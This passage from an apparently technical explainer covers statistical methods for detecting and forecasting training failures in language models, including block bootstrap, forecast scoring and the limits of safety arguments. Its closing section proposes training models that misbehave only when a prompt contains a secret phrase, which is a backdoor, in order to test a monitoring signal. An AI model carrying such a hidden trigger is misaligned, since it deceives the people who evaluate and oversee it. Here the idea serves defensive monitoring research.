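If r_xz = 0.9 and r_yz = 0.8, controlling for z reduces a correlation of 0.72 between x and y to 0, and one of 0.80 to 0.31. The correction accounts only for the quantities included as controls, so a change in the learning rate that moved both curves would still make them correlate if the learning rate was left out.

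Even after these corrections, a correlation can seem more certain than it is, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. If each of two series has an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one checkpoint to the next, 148 checkpoints provide about as much information about their correlation as 16 independent ones. The usual test for a rising trend in a warning signal does not account for this, and Boettiger and Hastings point out that with enough data it will show a significant trend whether or not there is a warning.

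A block bootstrap gives a more reliable margin of error because it preserves the dependence between neighbouring checkpoints. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of consecutive checkpoints, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new series is as long as the old one, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the correlation varies. For Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues used blocks of 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints and took the differences before drawing the blocks, so that no false jump appeared where two blocks met.

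The analyst should also fix the block length in advance. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) chose its block length by simulating temperatures with a steady trend and no acceleration, so every detection was false. A test meant to give false detections 5% of the time gave them 9.4% to 10.9% of the time when the blocks were too short, and 5.6% to 6.2% of the time with blocks of 15 months or more. Resampling one training run can't show how the results would differ with another seed, so an analyst who has many runs should resample whole runs instead.

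A real correlation may still be useless for prediction. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) damaged Pythia-1B by resetting or randomising layers, and compared its accuracy with several measures computed from the weights alone. The correlations were weak to moderate, but a fitted line explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, because similar values of a measure occurred with both high and low accuracy.

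### Scoring a forecast of the time left

According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, even a valid warning signal in ecology indicates only that a system is nearing instability, not when it will change or what will follow. Engineers who maintain machinery often need a forecast of the remaining life, and they score it by comparing the predicted time with the actual time at several points before the failure. Suppose a training run fails at step 10,000:

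| Step | Steps left | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 38% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 5% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 35% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 15% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 5% |

One measure, the prognostic horizon, is the time between the first acceptable forecast and the failure. If errors of up to 20% are acceptable, the horizon here is 6,000 steps. But the forecast at step 6,000 is poor again, so a stricter version, which starts counting only when forecasts become acceptable and stay so, gives 2,000 steps. A second measure, alpha-lambda accuracy, checks whether the forecast at a chosen fraction of the run is within a set percentage of the true value. (Lambda is that fraction and is unrelated to the LLC.) Scores often penalise overestimates of the remaining time more than underestimates, because the failure then comes sooner than forecast.

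All these measures can be calculated only when the time of failure is known, and a person watching a live run doesn't know it. That person needs to know how often a forecast of "failure in about 2,000 steps" is right. Researchers can work this out by grouping forecasts from many runs by the predicted time to failure and checking how often each group was right. They should also include healthy runs, since a forecast of failure in a run that never fails is a false alarm.

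### What a safety argument could claim

If researchers know only that a quantity differs between failed and healthy models they have already examined, they can use it in a safety argument to describe those models. It might help explain what changed inside them, but it doesn't support any claim about a new model.

If the quantity also identifies failed models among new runs, with known error rates, researchers can argue that it would probably have detected a failure of the tested kind. Such a signal is most valuable when output tests might miss the failure. To show that it works in those cases, researchers could train models to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, keep that phrase out of the ordinary evaluations, and see whether the quantity still flags the models.

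A claim that a signal predicts failures requires that its alarms in new runs come early enough to act on and are more reliable than those of its rivals. A safety argument would then rely mostly on the absence of an alarm. In the example with a 2% base rate, 884 of the 1,000 checkpoints have no alarm and 2 of those precede a failure, so the absence of an alarm lowers the risk from 2% to about 0.2%. If the 90% detection rate came from detecting 18 of 20 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 68%, and the risk when there is no alarm would be about 0.7%. Both risk estimates apply only to the kinds of model, training and failure that the study covered.
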